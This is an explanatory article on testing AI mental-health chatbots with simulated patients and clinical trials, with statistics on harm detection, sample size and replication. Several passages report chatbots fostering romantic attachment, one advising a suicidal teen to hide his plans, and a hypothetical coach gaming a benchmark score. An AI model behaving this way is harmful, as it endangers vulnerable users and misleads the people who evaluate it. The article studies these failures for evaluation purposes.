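Testers begin by writing a persona of a 34-year-old woman who is two months behind on her rent, is hiding it from her sister, and will mention thoughts of suicide only if the coach asks how she has been sleeping. They also specify how she writes and what she does if the coach changes the subject.

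A language model then plays her for 30 messages or more. The developers run the conversation many times, because both this model and the coach reply differently each time. They also run a control version in which she has the same life and manner of writing but no thoughts of suicide. Without the control, they can't tell whether a worrying reply is a response to her distress or the coach's usual style.

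Next, people or another language model score every reply against written rules. A reply might score 0 if the coach asks directly about suicide and 3 if it tells her to keep her plans private. Finally, clinicians read a sample of the conversations without seeing the scores. They judge whether the persona behaves like a real patient and score the replies themselves, so the developers can check the first scores against theirs.

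### CoMPASS and its two judges

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to see whether chatbots encourage people to treat them as friends or lovers. The researchers wrote four personas, including Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old engineer who starts with small talk. In the control condition, Ray stays friendly but makes no emotional demands on the chatbot. In the others, he increasingly treats it as a person, grows attached to it, relies on it instead of other people, or does all three. The researchers ran each persona in each condition five times with each of eight models, for up to 12 exchanges, which produced 800 conversations.

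Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge. By its scores, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more when the persona escalated in all three ways than in the control condition. The other two were Claude models. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok.

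The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but their scores differed. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score. If one judge scores a control reply 0 and a reply under pressure 2, and the other scores them 1 and 2, both rate the reply under pressure as worse, but the second judge's scores show half the effect. With GPT-5.2's scores, the ratio between the highest and lowest models fell from 7.1 to 2.4, and only four of the eight models got significantly worse under combined pressure.

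The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the users, so a quirk in how it portrays loneliness could affect every conversation. No clinician or other person scored the replies, and Singh and colleagues call such scoring the necessary next step. The ranking covers models that were free to use in April 2026, and companies have released newer ones since.

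### Simulated patients who drink

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated whole courses of therapy. Their 15 patient personas all had a drinking problem but differed in how severe it was and how ready they were to change. After every message, the model playing the patient updated ten scores, such as hopelessness on a scale of 1 to 5. Between weekly sessions, it wrote a diary of the patient's week and chose which bad outcomes on a list, including relapse, dropout and suicide, had occurred.

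The researchers paired each chatbot with 30 patients for up to four sessions. Other patients "read" a government booklet on drinking instead. The therapy instructions in the table told the model to use motivational interviewing and explained what to do in a crisis.

| What the patients used | Bad outcomes | Psychological crises, such as psychosis | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
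| Gemini with therapy instructions | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| The booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Therapy instructions seemed to make ChatGPT worse overall, which would have been hard to predict from reading them. In one conversation that went wrong, a patient described his depression as a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot debated how to get out of the mine instead of asking about him. He ended up saying there was no "me" left.

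Nine clinicians and graduate students rated the simulations 3.77 out of 5 for realism. They thought the bad outcomes made sense, though one said a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". But the bad outcomes were far too common. Over four weeks, the booklet's 30 simulated readers averaged at least four bad outcomes each per week, and four of them killed themselves. A government would withdraw a booklet that did this to real people. Giving the model a list of bad outcomes to choose from probably made it more likely to choose some. The counts may help to compare chatbots, but they aren't estimates of what would happen to real patients.

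### Why a better score need not mean a better outcome

Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that no study has shown that tests with role-played patients, long used in clinical training, can predict which real patients will get worse. A language model sets a simulated patient's level of hopelessness, for example by raising it from 4 to 5. If the model wrongly predicts what upsets people, the wrong replies will score well.

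A chatbot can also score well on a test by driving people away. Steenstra and colleagues included a deliberately cruel chatbot as a check on their method. Its patients had fewer recorded self-harm crises than Character.AI's, apparently because they all quit after one session, before any crisis could appear. In CoMPASS, conversations with Claude Haiku nearly always ended early, after it repeatedly declined the user's advances. That may be right for someone like Ray, but the benchmark can't show whether a real widower would then ring a friend, find a more flattering chatbot or sit alone.

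The problem gets worse if developers train a system until it passes the test. The coach might learn to remind users in every reply that it is only an AI. Its attachment score could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while some isolated users feel rejected and get worse, which only a trial with people would reveal.

Simulations are most useful for finding specific failures cheaply, without putting anyone at risk. If the coach encourages even one suicidal persona to keep her plans private, its makers should fix it, whatever its average score. Passing the simulations is weaker evidence about the coach's safety, partly because real conversations are much longer. In a preliminary run of 36 exchanges, Singh and colleagues saw a Grok model call the user "my beloved" and support a choice to live entirely for the chatbot.

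### Watching for harm during a trial

In a trial, an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant's health, whatever the cause. It is serious if, for example, it kills someone or puts them in hospital. MYRIAD recorded two serious events, a terminal diagnosis and a death from natural causes, both among teachers in the mindfulness schools. An independent committee decided that the lessons had caused neither. Researchers should record events before anyone judges the cause, because a team that believes in its app can easily attribute an event to something else, such as a participant's divorce.

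Deterioration is a worsening in one person that is larger than measurement error would readily produce. A common formula for the smallest such change is:

1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

In the second trial by Beloborodova and colleagues, the depression and anxiety scales had an SD of 10 and a reliability of about 0.95, so a change of less than 6.2 points could be measurement error. The researchers counted a rise of only 3 points as worsening, and found it in 11.8% of people for depression and 10.1% for anxiety. With that threshold, measurement error alone would make about 17% of people whose feelings hadn't changed seem to have worsened. The trial's rates were lower because most people improved. For the coaching app, the thresholds given earlier, 4 points on the GAD-7 and 6 on the PHQ-9, would be safer.

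As with the other measures, researchers need to ask every group the same questions about harm. For example, they can ask "In the past week, has anything upset you so much that you couldn't do what you had planned?", which people without the app can answer too, unlike "Did the app upset you?" They can then ask app users separately what they think the cause was.

The trial's crisis plan should state who reads worrying answers, how quickly that person must call the participant, and what happens overnight. The app also needs its own plan. Steenstra and colleagues checked whether chatbots asked directly about the danger, tried to reduce it, gave emergency numbers and alerted a person. If the trial has staff on call but the product won't, the trial will probably understate the risk to customers, and the company should say so.

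Stopping rules set out in advance what would end the trial early. The researchers might pause recruitment after a suicide attempt in any group until an independent committee has reviewed it. The committee could also compare how many people in each group had got worse halfway through, and stop the trial if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With 500 people in each group and 30 worse in the control group, the committee would stop the trial if at least 53 were worse in the app group. A looser rule would catch smaller harms but would stop more trials of safe apps by mistake, especially if the committee checked the results often.

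### How many people it takes

If 300 people use the coaching app in a trial and none attempts suicide, that doesn't show the app is safe, because the true rate of attempts could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To estimate this upper limit quickly, statisticians divide 3 by the number of people, so no attempts among 1,500 people would still allow a rate of 1 in 500.

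The same arithmetic shows how many people a study needs to see a rare event at all. If an event happens to 1 person in 1,000, the chance that it happens to none of 3,000 people is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, again about 5%. So researchers would need about 3,000 app users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A single case would not show that the app caused the event, since it might have happened anyway.

Deterioration is much more common, but it also happens without the app. In the personal-advice trial described earlier, 6 to 8% of people got worse in every condition. Suppose that 6% of the control group deteriorates and the app raises this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about:

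(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.06)² = 7.84 × 0.13 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,550 people

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Of the AI trials described so far, only the experiment with 12,365 French adults had groups that large. When a smaller trial reports no significant difference in harm, it usually had too few participants to detect one.

The number needed to harm makes such a difference easier to picture. If 8% of app users and 6% of the control group deteriorate, the risk difference is 2 percentage points, and the number needed to harm is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. For every 50 people who get the app, one more deteriorates than would have without it. Among a million customers, that is 20,000 more people.

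The number needed to harm should also have a confidence interval. With 2,550 people in each group, the risk difference would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the number would lie between 29 and 167. With 200 in each group, the risk difference would run from −3 to +7 points. The app might then harm one person in 14, harm nobody or protect one in 33, so quoting "50" alone would be misleading. The number also depends on what counts as harm. In the four-week trial of warm chatbots, the figure of 23 referred to a pattern in people's ratings, not illness.

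### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Some harms are too rare to show up in any trial, so people notice them only after release. Singh and colleagues cite two lawsuits in the United States over the deaths of teenagers. According to the complaint in Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in 2024, a fourteen-year-old became romantically attached to a chatbot, which then encouraged him to kill himself. Raine v. OpenAI, filed in 2025, concerns a sixteen-year-old who had become isolated and dependent on a chatbot. A later analysis of his transcripts indicated that the chatbot had advised him not to tell his family about his plans.

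A legal complaint gives only one side's account, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that researchers would otherwise never see. Chat logs can prove that a system said something dangerous and roughly how long it kept doing so. That is enough reason to fix the system. The logs can't show whether the boy would have lived without the chatbot, but a chatbot that discourages someone from telling his family has clearly taken away a chance for him to get help.

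Delusions are harder to trace to a cause. The evidence that a chatbot caused one is stronger if the person had no history of psychosis, took the details of the belief from the conversations, and recovered after losing access. But heavy use may instead be an early symptom of mania, since someone at the start of a manic episode may sleep two hours a night and spend the rest of the night talking to a chatbot. For dependence, usage records can show that someone talked to a companion chatbot for five hours a day, but not whether they had tried to stop or what they had given up.

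Reports like these don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed. In a close parallel from meditation research, Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 60 Buddhist practitioners about difficulties with meditation, and 73% had been moderately or severely impaired. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* notes that the study doesn't show how common such difficulties are, because only people who had experienced them could take part.

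Even when we know how many people use an app, we need a comparison to tell whether it causes harm. Suppose that newspapers report 20 suicides in a year among a million American users of a companion app. About 14 in every 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year, so we would expect about 140 suicides among a million people even if the app had no effect. The 20 reported deaths might be among 140 that would have happened anyway, or among 200, of which the app caused 60. The users may also be younger or lonelier than the general population, which would change the expected number.

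### What companies can count

A company knows how many users it has, so it can calculate rates. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

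These are rates of distress among users, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused it. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and many of them will tell a chatbot. False flags can also inflate the rates. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 users who had no such thoughts, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%.

For rare illnesses, researchers can start with the patients. They might ask 200 people admitted to hospital with a first psychosis, and 400 similar people without one, how much they used chatbots three months before the patients' symptoms began. If 60 of the patients and 80 of the others had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (80 ÷ 320) = 1.7 times as high among the patients. Asking about use before the symptoms began reduces the risk of counting use that the illness caused, but psychosis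 can develop so slowly that some of the earlier use may still be an early symptom.

When companies release a new version, they can get better evidence by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of the users who have agreed to such tests. Suppose that signs of suicidal planning appear in 1.5 of every 1,000 users of the old version and 2 of every 1,000 users of the new one. Detecting that rise would take about 110,000 people in each group, which is more than almost any university could recruit but only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company would still have to check whether the new version had made people more suicidal or just more willing to talk about suicide, for example by sending both groups the same short questionnaire outside the app.

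## Setting the sample size, fixing the analysis and repeating the study

A trial of the coaching app's main claim needs far fewer people than a search for rare harms. The trial's size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, which they should choose before they recruit anyone.

### The smallest effect that matters

One way to choose it is to ask people what they notice, as in the depression trials described earlier. For back pain, which patients often mark on a 100-millimetre line, the smallest difference they notice is 9 millimetres, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*.

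The makers of the invented app could run a pilot in which people rate their calmness at the start and after four weeks, then say whether they feel any different. Suppose ratings rise by 8 points among those who say they feel slightly calmer and by 2 points among those who say they feel about the same. The 6-point gap is a reasonable estimate of the smallest change people notice. If the SD is 20 points, the gap is 0.3 SD.

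A smaller average effect can still matter. An average gain of 3 points might mean that half the users gain 6 points and the rest gain nothing, which could make a free app well worth using. A college paying for every student to use it might reasonably want a larger average gain.

### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

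Here *d* is the effect in SD units. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the calculation for deterioration, so the formula gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power).

| Smallest effect to detect | Points of calmness | People per group | People per group, adjusting for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 6 | 174 | 89 |
| 0.1 SD | 2 | 1,568 | 800 |
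| 0.05 SD | 1 | 6,272 | 3,199 |

Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A study could need a sample as large as the one in the last row. In the earlier example with several control groups, only 1 of the 8 points that app users gained was specific to the app. If mood scores also have an SD of 20, testing whether the AI adds that point would take more than 12,000 people, split between two groups.

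The last column shows how many fewer people a trial needs if they also fill in a questionnaire at the start. People who begin calm tend to end calm, so some of the spread in the final scores was there before the trial. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the required number of people by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, that is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the trial needs about half as many people. The reduction is usually smaller at a three-month follow-up, because the correlation weakens with time. Researchers also have to allow for dropouts. If a trial needs 89 people per group and they expect 20% to skip the final questionnaire, they have to recruit about 111 per group (89 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 111).

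The first invented trial, with 100 people in each group, was too small. Without adjustment, it had only about a 42% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25 SD. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In a trial of this size, a difference has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant. If the app's true effect is 3 points, only about 18% of such trials will find a significant benefit, and their estimates will all be at least 1.8 times the true effect. If journals publish only those trials, the effect will seem to shrink when someone runs a larger trial.

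### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that the treatment has no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them drew this conclusion from a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, although no trial can prove that it is exactly zero. Researchers set limits on either side of zero, such as −6 and +6 points on a calmness scale. They then test whether the effect is above −6 and, separately, whether it is below +6. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

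Suppose the researchers compare the app with the recorded breathing exercise. The table shows four possible results.

| People per group | App's advantage | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | −1.3 to 3.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 400 | 3 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 | The app is better, but not by enough to matter |
| 400 | 7 | 4.7 to 9.3 | 4.2 to 9.8 | The app is better, possibly by enough to matter |
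| 50 | 1 | −5.6 to 7.6 | −6.8 to 8.8 | Undecided |

Both the first and last trials found a non-significant advantage of 1 point, but only the larger one justifies telling people that the recording is about as good. Lakens calculates that an equivalence test with 80% power needs 191 people per group for limits of 0.3 SD and 1,713 for limits of 0.1 SD, if the true difference is zero. An ordinary test needs slightly fewer.

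By this standard, warm and cold chatbots had about the same effect on emotional health in Kirk's four-week trial, while the Headspace trial in Galway was inconclusive about well-being.

When researchers have no practical reason to choose particular limits, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, that would be 0.41 SD. This may work in laboratory psychology, but it is too generous for a product. A company could run a small trial, set wide limits and call its app equivalent to therapy when it might be 8 points worse. Limits based on what users notice avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the trial.

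### What to decide before the results are in

Preregistration means putting a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data. Researchers can still run other analyses later, but readers can tell which ones they had planned.

The plan should name one main outcome and specify the questionnaire, the date it will be given and how it will be scored. The invented app's trial has at least seven outcomes, from remembered calmness to dependence on AI. If the app had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a company that can choose its main outcome after seeing the results still has several chances to find a significant difference.

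The plan also has to cover people who don't answer the final questionnaire. Suppose 80% of the app group answer and average 62 for calmness, while everyone in the control group answers and averages 56. The apparent effect is 6 points. If the missing app users also averaged 56, the app group's true average is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 56 = 60.8, and the effect is 4.8 points. If they averaged 46, the effect is 2.8 points. Researchers can commit to reporting the result under both assumptions, so that nobody picks the more favorable one later.

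Finally, the plan should list any subgroups to be analysed, such as people who start out lonely. With enough subgroups, one is likely to show a benefit by chance. A more common mistake is to compare whether the effect is significant in each subgroup instead of comparing the effects themselves. If the app raises calmness by 6 points in women (95% interval 1 to 11) and 4 points in men (−1 to 9), the effect is significant only in women. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 9, so the trial gives no good evidence that the app works better for women.

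### Selective reporting in mindfulness trials

Mindfulness researchers often left these decisions open. In *Reporting of Positive Results in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Coronado-Montoya, Levis and colleagues (2016) examined 124 trials that compared mindfulness-based therapy with usual care, a waiting list or another inactive control. They counted 108 of the trials as positive, meaning that the abstract reported at least one significant mental health benefit.

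They then calculated how many positive trials to expect if mindfulness worked as well as individual therapy for depression, which has an effect of 0.55 SD. They considered this assumption generous because many mindfulness courses take place in groups and include people without a diagnosis. Even so, the expected number was only about 66. The true effect would have to be 1.03 SD for the expected number to reach 108.

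| Trial's chance of detecting an effect of 0.55 SD | Trials | Expected positive | Reported positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 15 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 25% to 50% | 45 | 15.7 | 39 |
| 50% to 75% | 34 | 21.1 | 33 |
| 75% or more | 30 | 26.1 | 26 |

The excess of positive results is in the smaller trials, as expected if small trials with disappointing results stayed unpublished. But it could have other causes. Small trials may have been less careful, and effects may have varied between treatments and patients. Any trial that measured several outcomes also had several chances to count as positive. Because of such problems, Coronado-Montoya and colleagues did not run a formal test for an excess of significant results.

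The registries gave more direct evidence. Of 21 registered trials that had ended by 2010, eight had been published 30 months later, all with positive results. The other 13 may not all have been negative, and delays are common elsewhere too. A separate study found that researchers published 46% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health within 30 months, not much more than the 38% here. But none of the 21 registrations adequately specified a single main outcome, so readers could not check whether the researchers had changed it in the published papers.

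Researchers had been criticising the methods of mindfulness research since at least 2002. *Is mindfulness research methodology improving over time?* (Goldberg, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 142 randomised trials in people with psychiatric conditions, published between 2000 and 2016, to see whether the methods had improved. It looked at six features: active controls, sample size, length of follow-up, checks that teachers delivered the course as intended, reports of the teachers' training, and analyses that included people who dropped out.

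None of the six improved significantly over the 16 years. About half of the trials had an active control, and about a third checked how the course was taught. The average trial had 85 people. Two groups of 42 have 80% power only to detect an effect of about 0.6 SD or larger. That is about 12 points, twice the 6-point difference that users of the invented app would notice.

This finding needs the same caution as any other non-significant result. Most of the trends pointed towards improvement. When Goldberg and colleagues left out one unusually strong trial from 2000, sample size, checks on teaching and the handling of dropouts all improved significantly, but the use of active controls did not, even though critics had asked for them most often. The number of good trials still grew as the field did, so reviewers had more to draw on.

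### Who runs the study

Researchers who believe in a treatment may get better results from it than others do, a problem known as researcher allegiance. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* reports a possible case. Across trials that measured compassion, the effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.42 when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study. It was 0.26 when someone else taught the course or participants followed written or recorded instructions. Only the first result was statistically significant, and according to the abstract, compassion increased only under that condition.

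This repeats the subgroup mistake, because the difference between 0.42 and 0.26 was not itself significant. The review's other finding is weaker still. It reports that compassion rose compared with passive controls but not active ones, yet the estimates were nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.37, and the result for active controls was just less precise. The pattern for teachers is a good reason to investigate allegiance, but there were too few trials to establish it. Even if the difference is real, it could mean that committed teachers teach better.

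The review also gives an example of how hopes can affect reporting. In one study of prejudice, the researchers described a result that favoured meditation as marginally significant, with a *p*-value of 0.069. On the next page, they described a result that didn't favour it as non-significant, though it had the same *p*-value. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) A registered threshold would have required them to treat both results alike.

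An app's content is the same whether or not its developer is present, which removes part of the problem. The developer's enthusiasm can still affect the results through the recruitment emails, technical support and analysis. The makers of the coaching app could have an outside team contact participants and analyse the results with the groups labelled A and B, as Headspace did for the students in Galway.

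### The pen between the teeth

Critics and supporters of a finding can also test it together, as they did with the facial feedback hypothesis, the idea that facial expressions influence how people feel. In 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked people to rate how funny cartoons were while holding a pen in their mouths. Some held it between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, and others with their lips, which prevents one. Both groups believed the study was about doing tasks with parts of the body not normally used for them. On a scale from 0 to 9, the people with the forced smile gave the cartoons 5.14 on average, and the others gave them 4.32.

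The study became a textbook example, but nobody repeated it directly until 17 laboratories in eight countries did so for *Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016). An expert vetted the protocol, and the team tested its analysis on simulated data before seeing the real results. The replication had 1,894 participants, according to *Kinds of Replication*. The difference was 0.82 points in the 1988 study and 0.03 in the replication (95% interval −0.11 to 0.16), so any effect in these laboratories was probably at most a fifth of the original.

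The repeat differed from the original study. Wagenmakers and colleagues filmed participants to check how they held the pen, and defenders of the original finding argued that a camera makes people self-conscious and interferes with their feelings. The team also chose new cartoons and asked people how amused they felt instead of how funny the cartoons were.

Supporters, critics and undecided researchers, Strack among them, then formed the Many Smiles Collaboration and agreed on a new experiment. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reports its results from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Each person made a happy and a neutral expression using one of three methods, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each.

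| How people made the expression | Extra happiness after the happy one (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Copying a photo of an actor | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| Moving particular face muscles as instructed | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.56) |
| Holding a pen in the mouth | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |

These figures come from the 1,504 people who remained after strict exclusions, mainly of anyone who showed any sign of having guessed the aim. The effect of a happy pose was larger among people who had guessed, so demand probably adds to the effect but doesn't explain all of it. When Coles and colleagues relaxed the exclusions, the pen had a small but significant effect of 0.14 points. This could mean the larger sample revealed a real effect, or that more people were giving the expected answer.

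Nobody filmed these participants, so a camera can't explain the weak result for the pen. But they held each pose for only five seconds and rated happiness instead of amusement, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the 1988 study either. A newer study, *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, found that holding a pen between the teeth led people to rate happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones. The pen's effect is therefore still disputed.

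The collaboration found that deliberately smiling can make people feel slightly happier, by about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photos, but that the famous pen exercise, which hides its purpose, is unreliable. If the researchers had tested only the pen, they might have dismissed the whole idea, and if they had tested only copied smiles, they might have thought the 1988 finding had held up. If a repeat of the coaching app trial fails, the app's makers should likewise vary the exercises to find out which parts work.

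### Reappraisal in 87 countries and regions

The second large test was of reappraisal, which means finding a different meaning in the same facts and is also one of the invented app's techniques. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups (*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*, 2021). One group learned to see the situation differently, for example by thinking of simple things they could do to stay safe. Another learned to look for good that might come of it, such as stronger friendships. An active control group reflected on their thoughts and feelings, and a passive control group responded as they normally would. The analysis covered 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions.

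The table shows the benefit of the two kinds of reappraisal together, compared with the two control groups together.

| What people rated | Fall in negative emotions | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about photos they saw | 0.39 SD | 0.59 SD |
| Feelings at that moment | 0.31 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Feelings about the pandemic | 0.24 SD | 0.27 SD |

All six results were in the direction the researchers had registered, and none of the 95% intervals came close to zero. An earlier review had estimated reappraisal's effect on felt emotion at 0.45 SD, so the large trial broadly confirmed what smaller studies had found. The two kinds of reappraisal differed by only 0.04 SD in their effect on negative feelings about the photos. That difference was statistically significant but, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.08 SD, too small to matter.

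The averages don't show how far reappraisal beat reflection alone, because pooling the controls mixes a demanding comparison with an easy one. Wang and colleagues excluded about 24 to 25% of people in three of the groups but only 17% in the passive control group, whose instructions were shorter, though the conclusions stayed the same when everyone was included. James Gross, who created the process model of emotion regulation, was one of the researchers, but the registered plan left little room for allegiance to affect the analysis. Participants also rated their feelings just after learning how to change them. The active control was meant to create similar expectations, but may not have done so fully.

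Both the smiling and the reappraisal studies were registered reports. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the results before the researchers know them, which makes negative findings less likely to go unpublished. The reappraisal trial is strong evidence that the technique can bring brief relief in many cultures, but it doesn't show that a chatbot teaches it well or that people would still feel better after a month of evening sessions.

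### Repeating a study when the product keeps changing

Unlike the pen used in the 1988 and 2016 studies, a chatbot may change every month. If a second trial of the coaching app doesn't reproduce the first result, that result might have been a fluke, or the company might have changed the app.

To tell these apart, the researchers should freeze the app's model version, instructions, memory settings and message filters for the length of the trial, and keep a copy. They should also save conversations, with users' consent, because the same settings can still produce different replies. Freezing is easiest with a model that anyone can download, like the Llama model in Kirk's trials. If a company rents its model from another firm, that firm may withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If an update is unavoidable during a trial, the researchers should give it to every app user at once and record the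 date.

Repeating the trial on the frozen version tests whether the first result was luck, while repeating it across several models tests whether the coaching method works more generally. Suppose the coaching makes people 4 points calmer on average across models, with an SD of 2 points between models. The effect with the next model would then usually lie between about 0 and 8 points. Adding thousands of people to a trial of one model would give a precise estimate for that model but would not narrow this range. A company that expects to change models often would learn more by dividing the same number of people among several models.

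Running a full trial after every update would be too slow. The company could instead run a bridging trial, a short comparison between the tested version and the new one. It might randomly assign users to one or the other for two weeks and check that the new version is not more than 2 points (0.1 SD) worse. Because the company has to rule out a difference in only one direction, the number needed per group is:

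2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,235 people

Adjusting for starting scores reduces this to about 630, if the correlation is again 0.7. That is a lot of people for a university to recruit, but not for a popular app.

Small losses can add up if the company compares each version only with the one before. A true loss of half a point would pass this test more often than not, and twelve such losses in a year would come to 6 points, more than the app's 5-point benefit in the earlier trial. The company should therefore compare every new version with the one from the original trial, for as long as that version still runs. After that, the company needs a new trial against usual life.

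Two weeks is also too short to see novelty wear off or attachment grow. Existing users may dislike a new version simply because they miss the old one, so the bridging trial should also include new users. A change to the app's memory or personality needs a longer trial than a spelling correction.

### Company trials and outside researchers

Companies are well placed to run such trials because they have the users and the old versions. They also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. *Trends in mental health clinical research*, a study of the main US trial registry, found that only 29% of 2,197 mental health trials completed by April 2015 had posted results there within three years. The odds of posting results, adjusted for other differences, were 30% lower for industry-funded trials than for those funded by the US government.

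Companies were not unusual in leaving results unposted, since trials with other funders, such as hospitals and academic medical centres, had 27% lower odds of posting them than company-funded trials. The type of treatment made a much larger difference, with drug trials having more than seven times the odds of trials of behavioural treatments. A coaching app is closer to a behavioural treatment than to a drug. Results may also appear in journals, so an empty registry entry doesn't prove that anyone hid them.

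A company that wants people to believe its results can give up some control. It can register the trial, let an outside team assign participants and hold the questionnaire data, and sign a contract that lets the team publish whatever it finds. Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the work. With an ordinary subscription they can test the app as customers get it, but the company may change the app halfway through without telling them. They need access to a frozen version, with a label they can cite, for perhaps two years after publication.

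Companies have fair reasons not to share everything. Chats about debt or a sister's illness are private even without names, and the app's instructions may be a trade secret. But outsiders can check the main result with questionnaire scores alone, and they can run a frozen version of the app without seeing its instructions. Academic teams can avoid the problem by using open models, as Kirk's team did, though fewer people may use the systems they test.
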